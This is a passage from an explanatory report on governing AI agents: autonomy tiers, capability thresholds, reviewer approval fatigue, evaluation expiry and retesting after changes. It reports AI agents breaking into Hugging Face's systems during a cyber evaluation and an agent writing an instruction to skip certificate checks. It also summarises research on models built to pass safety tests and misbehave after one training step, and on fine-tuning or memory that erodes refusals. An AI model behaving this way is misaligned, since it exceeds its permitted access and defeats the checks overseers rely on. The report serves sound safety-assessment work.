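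Sure also scores the controls around an agent on twelve dimensions, including authority, memory, tool safety and failure behaviour. A dimension scores 0 if nobody manages the behaviour, 2 if the control exists only on paper, 3 if software enforces it, and 4 if the company also monitors the behaviour and can replay it. Before production, an agent should score 3 or 4 on its high-risk dimensions. Sure notes that an agent that summarises public FAQs needs less evidence than one that can initiate refunds.

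The distinction between a written control and an enforced one is useful, and it would quickly expose the shop's untested cap. The readiness levels are less clear because they combine authority with evidence. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 adds monitoring and evidence at least as much as authority. An agent with wide authority and poor logs has no obvious place on the scale, whereas under the Profile it would be T4 with weak assurance. Sure's worked examples are illustrations, so they don't show whether the scores predict problems in real deployments.

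*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from ExxonMobil that rates an agent on both capability and permitted autonomy. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. Permitted autonomy runs from A1, where a person starts each task, to A5, where people only set policy. (These labels are unrelated to the Profile's action classes.) Reviewers first assess capability, which limits how much autonomy they can permit. They then choose a level within that limit based on the possible harm, whether people can reverse the actions and who is accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

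One of ExxonMobil's deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is C4 because it can break down that goal and carry out the whole job. But ExxonMobil runs it at A3, where a supervisor approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised reload of missing data could corrupt other systems that depend on the data. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, where it may only advise, because its conclusions are harder to verify and installing wrongly sized equipment in a well is hard to undo.

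The ceiling seems sensible for agents that plan their own work, but it fits narrow systems badly. Hsu and colleagues give real-time card-fraud decisions as an example of T4, since the model approves or declines payments within milliseconds under fixed rules. Zheng and colleagues would presumably rate a simple pattern-recognition model as C1, which limits it to A1. Yet a bank can reasonably let such a model act alone because it can do little else. Zheng and colleagues also say that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling.

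### Thresholds for what a model can do

Developers of the most advanced models use another kind of level, based on a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, where they could lead to "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route. High requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical requires them during development too.

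| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
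| AI self-improvement | Matches giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace |

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyber risk, and OpenAI still used almost the same wording for that threshold. A second model reached the Critical level in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

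Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments, which require stricter safeguards once a model passes a capability level. Two of its thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, CB-1 applies to a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. CB-2 concerns new weapons. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that CB-2 used to refer to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

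Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks more demanding. A model that speeds up an expert team but cannot replace its best specialist might have met the old description and not the new one. A statement that a model is below CB-2 should therefore name the policy version, just as a test result should name the agent version.

These thresholds can't replace deployment tiers because they concern what someone could do with a model, while a tier concerns what one agent may do in one place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as both Critical in cybersecurity and the most capable model OpenAI has broadly deployed, with strengthened safeguards. An agent built on Astra that only suggests replies to customers would still be T0. The refund agent could run on a model far below High and still lose the shop $15,000 a day. That loss is far too small to fall under OpenAI's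 thresholds, which are meant for damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

A model's abilities still affect how far a tier can rely on its controls. A payment cap that works with a model that never tries to evade it may fail with one that can find flaws in the harness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that sandboxing should not be the only means of containing highly capable models. OpenAI now assesses at each stage, from research to public release, whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. The shop could similarly retest its $500 cap whenever it moves to a model with much stronger cyber skills.

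### When approval becomes a reflex

Hsu and colleagues classify an agent by what its reviewers actually do, and they look for signs of real review in the approval log, such as time taken, edits and rejections. If a person had to approve each of the refund agent's payments, the agent would nominally be T2. But an employee who handled 10,000 requests in an eight-hour shift would have less than three seconds for each, so Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3.

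*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats it as a warning sign when reviewers spend less time but their approval rate stays the same, or when they spend no more time on complicated actions than on simple ones. Neither sign is conclusive, since reviewers might also speed up because the agent has become more reliable. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a more direct test in which the company plants harmless but wrong proposals, blocks them before they take effect and counts how many the reviewers catch. If the shop's reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted refunds, human approval would cut the possible 30 wrong payments a day to about 3, but if they caught only 10, about 27 would still go through.

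Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. Reports of problems can't show how often approval works, but these suggest that people switch it off when it takes too much effort.

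In the same consultation, Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. In the shop, this would mean openly accepting T3 and giving reviewers time for the cases they do see. Hsu and colleagues think T4 isn't necessarily worse, because an agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than one that relies on an inattentive supervisor. They admit that nobody has established which log patterns mark the boundary between T2 and T3, or whether catching planted errors predicts how reviewers handle unusual real ones. Employees would also need protection from managers who could misuse the results to punish them.

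### Low-risk parts and read-only agents

Suppose the shop split the refund agent's work between two agents. One reads the returns, and the other records approved refunds in an internal ledger. At midnight, the bank's software pays whatever is in the ledger. Together the agents cause money to move every night, even though neither has permission to move funds and the riskiest action in either Profile is A5, which counts as reversible.

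Hsu and colleagues address this by giving the combined system its own Profile, which records the action class that emerges from the chain, and by testing the chain as a whole. Zheng and colleagues found the same effect in capability, where agents that are each C3 alone form a C4 data-repair system. Both rules depend on someone noticing that the agents form a chain, which is harder if different teams own them. More agents also produce more activity for people to review, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that their scrutiny can start to decline as a result, long before any visible failure.

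An agent that only reads data can still do lasting harm. If it can read every customer's address and purchases, and shows them to the wrong employee, nobody can make that employee forget them. On the action axis alone, Hsu and colleagues rank a fully autonomous read-only agent below an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. The Profile lists "reversibility" as not applicable to reading, and a footnote excludes leaks and theft through security flaws.

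Hsu and colleagues add six modifiers to the autonomy tier. One records the sensitivity of the data an agent can access, which they say can materially raise the risk of a read-only agent. They give no rule for how much, but the shop could set its own, for instance by requiring the same assurance for agents that read customers' personal data as for agents that contact customers. A read-only agent can also do harm by giving bad advice. For example, an engineer may act on a wrong answer from ExxonMobil's field assistant.

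### Who decides the tier

A company that classifies its own agents has an incentive to choose a low tier, because a low tier means fewer tests and an earlier release. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this. Part of their answer is that a company must support a favourable classification with evidence, and an agent without it is classified as U. This helps, but the company also produces most of the evidence, and they say pilots are still needed to test whether the safeguards are sufficient. Laws can remove some of the choice, as the EU's AI Act does by assigning certain uses to risk classes.

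Independent assessors would make it harder to hide a weak result. Level 3 depends on them, but Hsu and colleagues leave open who qualifies, how to handle conflicts of interest and whether a registry should check samples of their work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes an early attempt by a model developer to use independent assessors. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models under a protocol with conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. The shop could learn something about a model from their findings, but they won't assess the shop's refund agent.

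The Profile also sets floors, which are conditions that an agent must meet however well it does elsewhere. The shop might require that the agent never try to send money to any account except the one that paid for the goods. An agent that tried this once in 1,000 cases would get no Profile, even if it handled the rest perfectly. Hsu and colleagues want companies to set the floors before testing, so that nobody can relax one after seeing a failure.

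A determined company could still set easy floors, or define the domain so narrowly that it excludes the difficult cases. The shop, for example, might claim reliability only for undisputed returns. But its agent would then have to recognise disputed returns and either hand them over or refuse them. If it handled even one itself, it would be operating outside the claim.

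## How long an evaluation result stays valid

After an agent passes the tests for its tier, its owner relies on the result for weeks or months, until a listed event triggers a rerun or the result reaches its expiry date.

A trigger acts sooner than an expiry date, but only if someone notices the event. Suppose the provider retrains the refund agent's model without changing its name. The agent's identifier stays at 5e0b, so no trigger applies, and the shop keeps relying on a test of a model it no longer uses. If the record expires after four months, the shop can rely on the outdated test for four months at most.

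An expired record is still true, but the shop may no longer give it as its reason for letting the agent pay customers.

### Why results age while the agent stays the same

The shop's 1,000 cases contain only the tricks it knew about when it wrote the cases. If a customer later discovers that the agent obeys instructions hidden in a photo of a damaged parcel, the shop can't learn from the old result how often this works.

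*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) points out that evaluation results also go out of date because people adapt to the system. Customers learn to game a chatbot. Underwriters who have followed a recommendation engine for ten years lose the independent judgement that the engine was originally compared against. Human safeguards can weaken in the same way. Staff who caught 90% of wrong refunds in the agent's first month may catch far fewer a year later, after hundreds of evenings of reviewing refunds that were nearly all correct.

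The refund agent may also have to deal with other agents. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, agents and AI browsers acting for customers bring a growing share of refund disputes to companies, and a company can't force them to identify themselves. In the report's hypothetical example, a booking agent passes its test in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens compete for scarce slots, and their strategies have changed. The test no longer resembles the booking agent's work, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

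The report suggests updating the simulated environment regularly and comparing the agent with its earlier behaviour. This comparison can show whether the agent has changed, but not whether its old behaviour has become inadequate. If the refund agent has always accepted polite, detailed stories, it will show no drift when every customer gets software that can write them.

Leaked test cases mostly make the next test less reliable. If the shop's cases appear on a public website and the agent can search the web, it may pass a rerun by finding the expected answers there. Engineers who know the cases may also write instructions that happen to fit them. The shop therefore needs some new cases for every renewal.

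A better test can overturn an earlier pass even when neither the agent nor the world has changed. In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, Kang and Wang (2026) used three different models to build and test agents that answer human-resources questions. The agent built on Amazon's Nova Pro scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions, just above the required 0.70. It scored 0.22 in conversations with several turns, a failure that weekly reruns of the single-question test would not have revealed.

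This explains how evaluation results can become outdated, but not how quickly. Neither Srivastava and Sah nor the multi-agent report measures how often a result stops being valid when the agent hasn't changed.

### Three ways to end a record's validity

The simplest design is a fixed expiry date, as in some AI developers' safety frameworks and in EU certificates. The record might last six months, after which the shop repeats the tests. This is easy to administer, but if the shop switched models in the second week, the record would formally stay valid for more than another five months.

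Most proposals therefore combine a date with material changes. In the Agent Reliability Profile, Hsu and colleagues include a validity function, *V*, made up of a window and a list of changes that void the Profile. The Profile lapses at whichever comes first. If the window starts at time *t*₀ and lasts for a period *W*, one can write this as

*V*(*t*) = 1 if *t* < *t*₀ + *W* and no voiding change has happened since *t*₀, and otherwise *V*(*t*) = 0.

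Hsu and colleagues note that a company could also treat the window and the triggers as two separate functions, which would help it decide what to do next. When a record has only aged past its window, the company can rerun the tests, but when a change voids the record, someone first has to work out what else the change affected.

In both of the draft's worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, an evaluation result stays valid for one month or until any material change. The draft describes these windows as tied to change rather than to the calendar, which seems odd, since an unchanged agent would still need twelve renewals a year.

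In the third design, which appears in a footnote, a company could revoke every Profile automatically after *N* days unless someone re-asserts or revalidates it based on fresh information. This is a good way to find agents that nobody looks after any more. If the engineer responsible for the refund agent leaves and nobody takes over, the approval lapses within *N* days instead of lasting until an annual review.

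But re-asserting a result doesn't validate it. An owner who signs a statement that nothing has changed can only rule out changes she would have noticed, and expiry is meant to catch the others. A weekly signature could still be useful between tests, as long as it doesn't extend the shop's deadline for rerunning them.

### The evidence-decay model

None of these designs determines how long the window should be. Srivastava and Sah treat age as a gradual loss of confidence. They write Conf(*D* | *E*) for how well the evidence *E* supports a decision *D*, such as keeping an agent in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rates the evidence, not the agent. In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic system and find it 94% accurate. One introduced it through a randomised rollout and recorded every case in which doctors disagreed with it, while the other has only the accuracy figure.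 The first hospital can defend its decision with much more confidence.

The decision is justified as long as confidence stays above a threshold, *τ*, which the organisation sets in advance and which should be higher where mistakes do more harm. Without new evidence, confidence sinks towards the level it would have with no evidence at all. Srivastava and Sah sketch the decline as an exponential curve with decay rate *λ*:

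Conf(*t*) = Conf₀ · e^(−*λ*(*t* − *t*₀))

Setting this equal to *τ* gives the time until renewal:

*W* = ln(Conf₀ / *τ*) / *λ*

Stronger initial evidence therefore lengthens the window, while a stricter threshold or faster decay shortens it.

The paper calls the curve illustrative and says that real decay is often sudden. A new attack can make a result nearly worthless overnight, and a smooth curve can't predict when that will happen. The paper also doesn't prescribe a way to measure confidence, so the formula can't yet be used to set a renewal date. It recommends basing renewals on an estimated rate of decay instead of habit. It suggests that evidence might last for years for a stable classifier in a stable setting, but only weeks for an agent in a shifting market, though these durations are also illustrative.

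The invented shop can use a simpler version. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance of a material change that nobody notices, independently of the other months. The chance that the result still holds after six months is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. To keep this chance above 80%, the shop must renew the result after four months, because 0.95⁴ is about 81% and 0.95⁵ is about 77%. This is the decay model with Conf₀ = 1 and *λ* ≈ 0.051, which gives a window of 4.35 months.

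No source supplies the 5%, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance of an unnoticed material change per month | Whole months before the chance that the result holds drops below 80% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22 |
| 2% | 11 |
| 5% | 4 |
| 10% | 2 |

The 74% is the chance that nothing material has changed, not the chance that the agent is safe, since many material changes will turn out to be harmless. The table also shows why better monitoring can be worthwhile. If the shop noticed half of the changes it now misses, the monthly rate would fall to 2.5% and the window would double to eight months.

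### An audit of 40 studies

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) measures how old evidence about AI models already is when it is published. Iacono collected 40 empirical studies published between July 2025 and July 2026, on subjects from medical diagnosis to coding. For each study, he counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to the study's publication.

| Finding | Result |
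|---|---|
| Median age of the newest model, all 40 studies | 281 days (range 11 to 939) |
| Median for 25 journal articles | 395 days |
| Median for 14 preprints | 56 days |
| Studies that tested at least one model family with a newer release already available | 35 of 40 |
| Studies that identified a model precisely, for instance by a dated release | 7 of 40 |
| Studies that clearly reran part of the work on a successor | 3 of 40 |

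Iacono chose the 40 studies to cover a wide range of subjects, not at random. He used an AI system to find candidates, and no second person checked his coding. The figures therefore describe these studies, not the whole field. Recent papers did not always contain recent evidence. The newest models in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were 455 to 722 days old.

If the shop relies partly on published tests of its model, much of that evidence may be most of a year old on the day it is published. The shop's own validity window could also start too late. A Profile contains an issue time and a validity interval, so a company could test an agent in January, sign the Profile in March and count one month from the signature. Counting from the day of the tests would avoid this.

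The audit doesn't show that results expire after 281 days or any other period. Iacono calls the "half-lives" in his title a metaphor and estimates no general rate of decay. The release of a newer model doesn't invalidate a test of the older one, and that test remains the relevant evidence if the shop still runs the older model.

He argues that each claim should have its own update schedule, because some go out of date faster than others. Statements about what current systems can do, or which requests they refuse, may no longer hold after the next release. Findings about how people work with a system often last longer. So the refund agent's record could have several validity periods, with a short one for its resistance to manipulation and a longer one for whether customers understand its messages.

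For claims that are both important and likely to change, Iacono proposes choosing a small set of cases in advance and running only those on a successor model. The set should include borderline cases, difficult cases and cases where an error would be dangerous. This could make interim checks much cheaper, but he leaves open whether such small sets predict the result of a full rerun. His own paper has a combined expiry rule, with a review due on 17 July 2027 or when important new evidence appears, whichever comes first.

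### What happens on the expiry date

An expiry date has an effect only if something enforces it. In the shop, the program that looks for a signed record when the agent starts could also check the date. The signature should cover the date, so that nobody can extend it without being detected. Since an agent may run for months without a restart, the program should also repeat the check between restarts, for instance before each payment.

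Kang and Wang built this kind of control into a registry, a central list of a company's agents. Each agent in it is marked as draft, approved, published, deprecated or retired. Published agents do real work, and other agents can find them through the registry. In the trial, a published agent's result went stale after seven days. When that happens, the registry flags the agent and automatically reruns its tests. If the agent passes, its result gets a new date. If it fails, the registry demotes it to deprecated, warns its users and, in their example, allows 30 days before retirement.

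The paper is inconsistent about when a stale result leads to demotion. Its table of transitions lists staleness itself as grounds for demotion, but the procedure it describes demotes an agent only after a failed rerun. The difference matters if the rerun never happens, perhaps because the test environment is down. Under the second rule, the agent could then stay published indefinitely with a stale result, so only the first rule is expiry in the strict sense.

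None of the six agents in the trial went stale. Kang and Wang changed the dates by hand and confirmed that the registry flagged the right agents. They estimated that four test cycles a month would cost $2.10 per agent, compared with $84 for 10,000 interactions with the most expensive model. But each cycle had only five prompts, and by the formula for clean results, five successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. At the same price per judgement, scoring 1,000 cases would cost about $105 a cycle, which is still cheap if a model can do the scoring reliably.

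A 30-day grace period would be too long for an agent that pays out money. If the refund agent issued 30 wrong $500 refunds a day, the shop would lose $450,000 in that time. The shop has three other options.

One option is to stop the agent, which is the safest way to protect the money but leaves 10,000 customers a day waiting. Before it stops, the agent should at least finish or hand over the refunds it has started.

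The shop can move the agent to a lower tier. Having staff approve every payment isn't practical, because at two minutes each, 10,000 requests a day would take about 42 full-time employees. Lowering the agent's cap from $500 to $50 might be practical. If 500 requests a day are for more than $50, about two employees could handle them, and 30 wrong refunds by the agent would cost at most $1,500. The lower tier also needs valid evidence, but the shop could decide in advance that the same test supports the $500 cap for one month and the $50 cap for three.

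Finally, it can keep the agent running under an exception. Hsu and colleagues give the Profile a field for exceptions and accepted risks, so that anyone who relies on the Profile can see them. An exception should name the person who accepts the risk, the reason and an end date, because without an end date the agent could run indefinitely on an expired evaluation.

### Rolling back to a version whose result has lapsed

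Suppose the shop replaces 5e0b with a newer version after three months, and 5e0b's record expires a month later. In the fifth month, the newer version starts paying refunds for goods that customers never returned. The obvious response is to roll back to 5e0b, but the start-up check would block it because its record has expired.

Kang and Wang's registry would require a deprecated version to pass its tests and be approved again before it returned to work. This is sensible when there is time, but in an emergency the rule could keep a version known to be harmful in use because the alternative's record has expired. An expired record isn't evidence that the agent has become dangerous, so the shop would be right to prefer 5e0b if those two versions were its only choices.

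The team can renew the old version's evaluation record before introducing the new version, and keep it valid for as long as a rollback is likely. This avoids a rollback to a version whose record has lapsed, but the team pays for two sets of tests for a while. A cheaper option is to agree in advance on an exception that allows a rollback to a lapsed version for a few days, with the $50 cap, while the tests run.

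### Older certificates for secure products

Computer security has dealt with expiring evaluations for much longer. Hsu and colleagues take their idea of graded assurance from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Common Criteria certificates normally last five years. If a developer changes a certified product, a procedure called assurance continuity requires an analysis of the change's impact. The product can keep its certificate without a full evaluation if the change is minor, but it must be evaluated again if the change is major. Some certification bodies also reassess unchanged products against newer attacks, which can show that an evaluation is out of date even though the product's version is the same.

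FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, provides a precedent for exceptions to expiry. A validation normally lasts five years, after which the module moves to a historical list. Federal agencies should not buy a module on that list for new systems, but they may keep using it in existing ones if they assess the risk themselves.

The procedures apply to agents better than the validity periods do, and five years would be far too long for the refund agent. A certified product is a fixed piece of software or hardware that the buyer can identify, but the refund agent depends on a hosted model that its provider can change on any day. It also talks to customers who are looking for ways around it.

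### Are the dates arbitrary?

An evaluation result can reasonably have an expiry date even though nothing special happens on that day, just as a lift has an inspection date. Some intervals are still better than others, and the shop can choose one by weighing the cost of testing against the loss from testing too late.

Let *C* be the cost of a renewal, *h* the monthly chance of an unnoticed material change, and *L* the monthly loss while a change goes unnoticed. With a renewal every *T* months, a change will on average happen halfway through the window and do damage for *T*/2 months. As long as *hT* is small, the average monthly cost is about

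*C*/*T* + *hLT*/2,

which is lowest at *T* = √(2*C* / (*hL*)).

Suppose a renewal costs $11,250, mostly for people to review the results, and an unnoticed change leads to 30 wrong refunds a day, which cost $450,000 a month. A test of 1,000 independent cases would detect such a change about 95% of the time. With *h* at 5%, the best interval is one month. If staff still checked refunds every evening and caught 90% of the errors, the loss would be a tenth as large and the best interval would be about three months. Without the evening checks, if automatic scoring reduced the cost of a renewal to about $113, the best interval would be three days.

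The 80% floor gave a four-month window because it didn't account for how serious a mistake would be. The formula does, which explains why riskier tiers need shorter windows, but it still depends on the invented 5%.

The other objection is that people stop taking frequent renewals seriously. If the refund agent has passed eleven times in a row, whoever signs the twelfth renewal may barely look at it, for the same reasons that people can start approving an agent's actions by reflex. The shop could check for this by occasionally submitting a deliberately faulty version for renewal and seeing whether anyone refuses it. New test cases also help, because rerunning the same ones will mostly repeat the earlier results.

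One advantage of regular renewals is that they give the shop the data it needs to set the expiry date properly. Each renewal shows whether the shop has missed a material change since the last one. With a single agent, the shop learns very slowly, since two years of monthly renewals without finding a missed change would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 12% a month. A company with 100 agents could collect 100 agent-months of data in one month, although agents that share a model provider may all change on the same day and so count as far fewer than 100.

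## Which changes to an agent call for new tests

Expiry dates protect the shop against changes that nobody notices. But the shop's own engineers make many of the changes to the refund agent, and for those changes the shop can decide whether to repeat the tests before the new version handles real requests.

An agent should be retested after a material change, which is a change to the agent or its use that could alter the behaviour the evaluation measured. Laws have their own definitions of modification. Whether a change is material depends partly on the evaluation. For example, moving the agent to slower servers would be material to a test of response times, but probably not to a test for unauthorised refunds.

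The word "could" makes this definition hard to apply, because almost any edit could alter an agent's behaviour in some way. A team that took the word literally would rerun all 1,000 cases after correcting a comma. Teams may be tempted to test only large changes instead.

### Small edits with large effects

The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) made a web-browsing agent built on a small open model begin every reply with "I can't". Its refusal rate on a set of harmful tasks rose from 0% to 100%, and its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

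An edit to an agent's instructions can also long outlast the reason for it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent rewrote another's instructions. Some of the practice tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which ordinary checks reject, so the rewriting agent added an instruction to skip the checks. Later versions inherited that instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean practice tasks.

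An engineer can read an edited instruction and guess its effect. Changes to the model itself are harder to judge because a model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can predict how the model will behave from a list of changed weights.

### What a test before an update cannot rule out

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, called gradient steps. Each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the model's error on a batch of examples. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) examines what testing a model before a gradient step can establish about the model after it.

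Let *O* be a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a question *x* and an answer *y* that the model should never give to it. A model *f* with weights *θ* is statically aligned if

*f*_θ(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair (*x*, *y*) in *O*.

Suppose that someone then updates the model with one gradient step of size *α* on a dataset *V*:

*θ*⁺ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*; *V*),

where *L* is the model's error on *V*. The model has post-update alignment if it still gives no forbidden answer with the weights *θ*⁺, whatever the step size. Bakman and colleagues regard this as a minimum requirement, since real updates usually take many steps.

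Under mild technical conditions, static alignment provably doesn't guarantee post-update alignment, whatever the forbidden answers and the update data. There is also a proof that no black-box test (one that uses only inputs and outputs) can certify post-update alignment, even with an unlimited number of questions.

The proof relies on the fact that two models can give identical answers with different weights, and then react differently to the same training. In a toy example, each model multiplies its input by two weights. The first model's weights are 1 and 1, and the second's are 0.1 and 10, so both return every input unchanged. Now both take one step of size 0.1 on a single example, with input 1 and correct answer 2, where the error is half the squared difference:

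| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 10 |
| Output for input *x* | *x* | *x* |
| Weights after the step | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.1 and 10.01 |
| Output for input *x* | 1.21*x* | 11.01*x* |

No question could have distinguished the two models before the step. The proof applies the same idea to matrices. It writes the last layer of a model as a product *W*₂*W*₁ and inserts an invertible matrix *A* and its inverse, which gives (*W*₂*A*)(*A*⁻¹*W*₁). *A* and its inverse cancel, so every answer stays the same, but the next gradient step has a different effect. With the right *A*, the updated model gives a chosen forbidden answer to a chosen question. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way can grow in proportion to the number of its hidden parameters.

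Bakman and colleagues then built such models from two small open ones, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model to behave well with its current weights but badly after one gradient step on 32 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. The experiments covered three kinds of bad behaviour: answering harmful requests, giving false answers to trivia questions, and revealing facts about fictitious authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table shows the results for Llama.

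| Test | Original model, before and after the step | Fragile model, before and after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% → 8.5% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 58.8% → 58.2% | 54.9% → 6.2% |
| Score for revealing the private facts (0 to 1) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

The fragile version of Mistral behaved similarly. Its share of safe responses fell from 94.8% to 4.4%, and its privacy score also rose from 0 to 1.

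Bakman and colleagues deliberately made these models fragile. Their experiments show that a clean test result doesn't rule out such fragility, but the paper explicitly leaves open how often ordinary training produces it. The results for the original models are slightly reassuring, since most of their scores barely changed. However, the original Mistral's share of safe responses to the AdvBench requests fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after a single training step on maths problems.

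Whether the hidden behaviour appeared also depended on the data used in the update. A step on a different set of general instructions still reduced the fragile Llama's safe responses to 22.3%, but a step on maths problems left them at 92.3%. An evaluator who tested this model with a sample update on maths problems before approving it would have found almost nothing wrong.

Given the theorem, the shop can't justify skipping tests on the grounds that the provider made only a small update to a model that had passed. Testing is still useful, because the same black-box tests that the fragile models passed before the step exposed them immediately afterwards.

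### The effects of ordinary changes

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of their own work. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on harmless demonstrations of web tasks. All three became better at their jobs and more likely to carry out harmful tasks:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
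|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

Hahm and colleagues describe this as a loss of safety, but it seems to combine two effects. Llama refused much less often than before. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often, so they probably did more harm mainly because they had become more competent. If the refund agent's old model passed its tests partly because it was not competent enough to complete a fraudulent refund, any improvement to the model could reveal a problem that was already there.

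The same thing happened when they fine-tuned two commercial models on programming tasks. The share of harmful tasks completed rose from 50.2% to 77.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 30.1% to 42.0% for GPT-4o mini. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of two small models, though less than harmful training data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the internal mechanism that triggers refusals, which would explain why the subject of the training data matters so little. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

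An agent can also change considerably while its weights stay the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) let an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B store memories of its past programming tasks, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. When the researchers instead let software optimise the agent's workflow (the sequence of steps in which it calls the model), the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In both cases, the agent had practised only on ordinary programming problems.

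New tools can make new kinds of failure possible. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested agents that write tools for themselves and save them for later. Before the agents could do this, none of the attacks in the test succeeded. Afterwards, when an agent reused one of its tools in a sensitive task, between 24% and 56% succeeded, depending on the model. There were only 25 such cases, and the initial zero may be partly built into the test, since an agent can't misuse a tool that doesn't exist yet. For the same reason, a clean result from before the tool existed is not evidence that the agent is safe with it.

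These studies mostly tested changes that were expected to cause trouble, so they can't show what share of all edits is harmful. They do show that harmless intentions and harmless training data are not good reasons to skip a test.

### Changes that void a result

In the Agent Reliability Profile, Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void a result, changes that require partial retesting, and changes with no effect on the claim. Each Profile carries an "invalidation list" in a form that software can read. According to the draft, the following changes ordinarily void a Profile:

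- expansion to a new operational design domain
- a new class of action with more serious consequences
- removal of a critical control
- new access, for which the draft's example is a revised owner
- new paths by which agents can delegate work to one another
- a change to the model or harness that can alter the tested behaviour

To illustrate the list, the draft uses a bank's agent that handles problem payments. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, which is a change on the list, the Profile is suspended until someone retests the agent. The bank's governance committee can see the suspension in its inventory the same day.

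Most of the entries are useful because the shop can check them without predicting how the agent will behave. For example, it knows whether it has started selling in a new country. The last entry is much less helpful because it restates the definition of a material change. The draft doesn't separate changes that need partial retesting from those that need none, and Hsu and colleagues list the choice between full and limited retesting as an open research question.

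### Which conclusions an update reopens

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, offers a way to decide how much to retest. He treats an evaluation as a chain of inferences from the cases someone observed to cases nobody has observed yet. An inference is "projectible", a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, if there are good grounds for extending it in this way. Reynolds describes each end of an inference by five properties, which for the refund agent might be:

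| Property | Value for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Object | Version 5e0b |
| Population | Refund requests of up to $500 from customers in one country |
| Conditions | The mock payment system and the saved sets of customer notes |
| Outcome | Whether the agent made an unauthorised refund |
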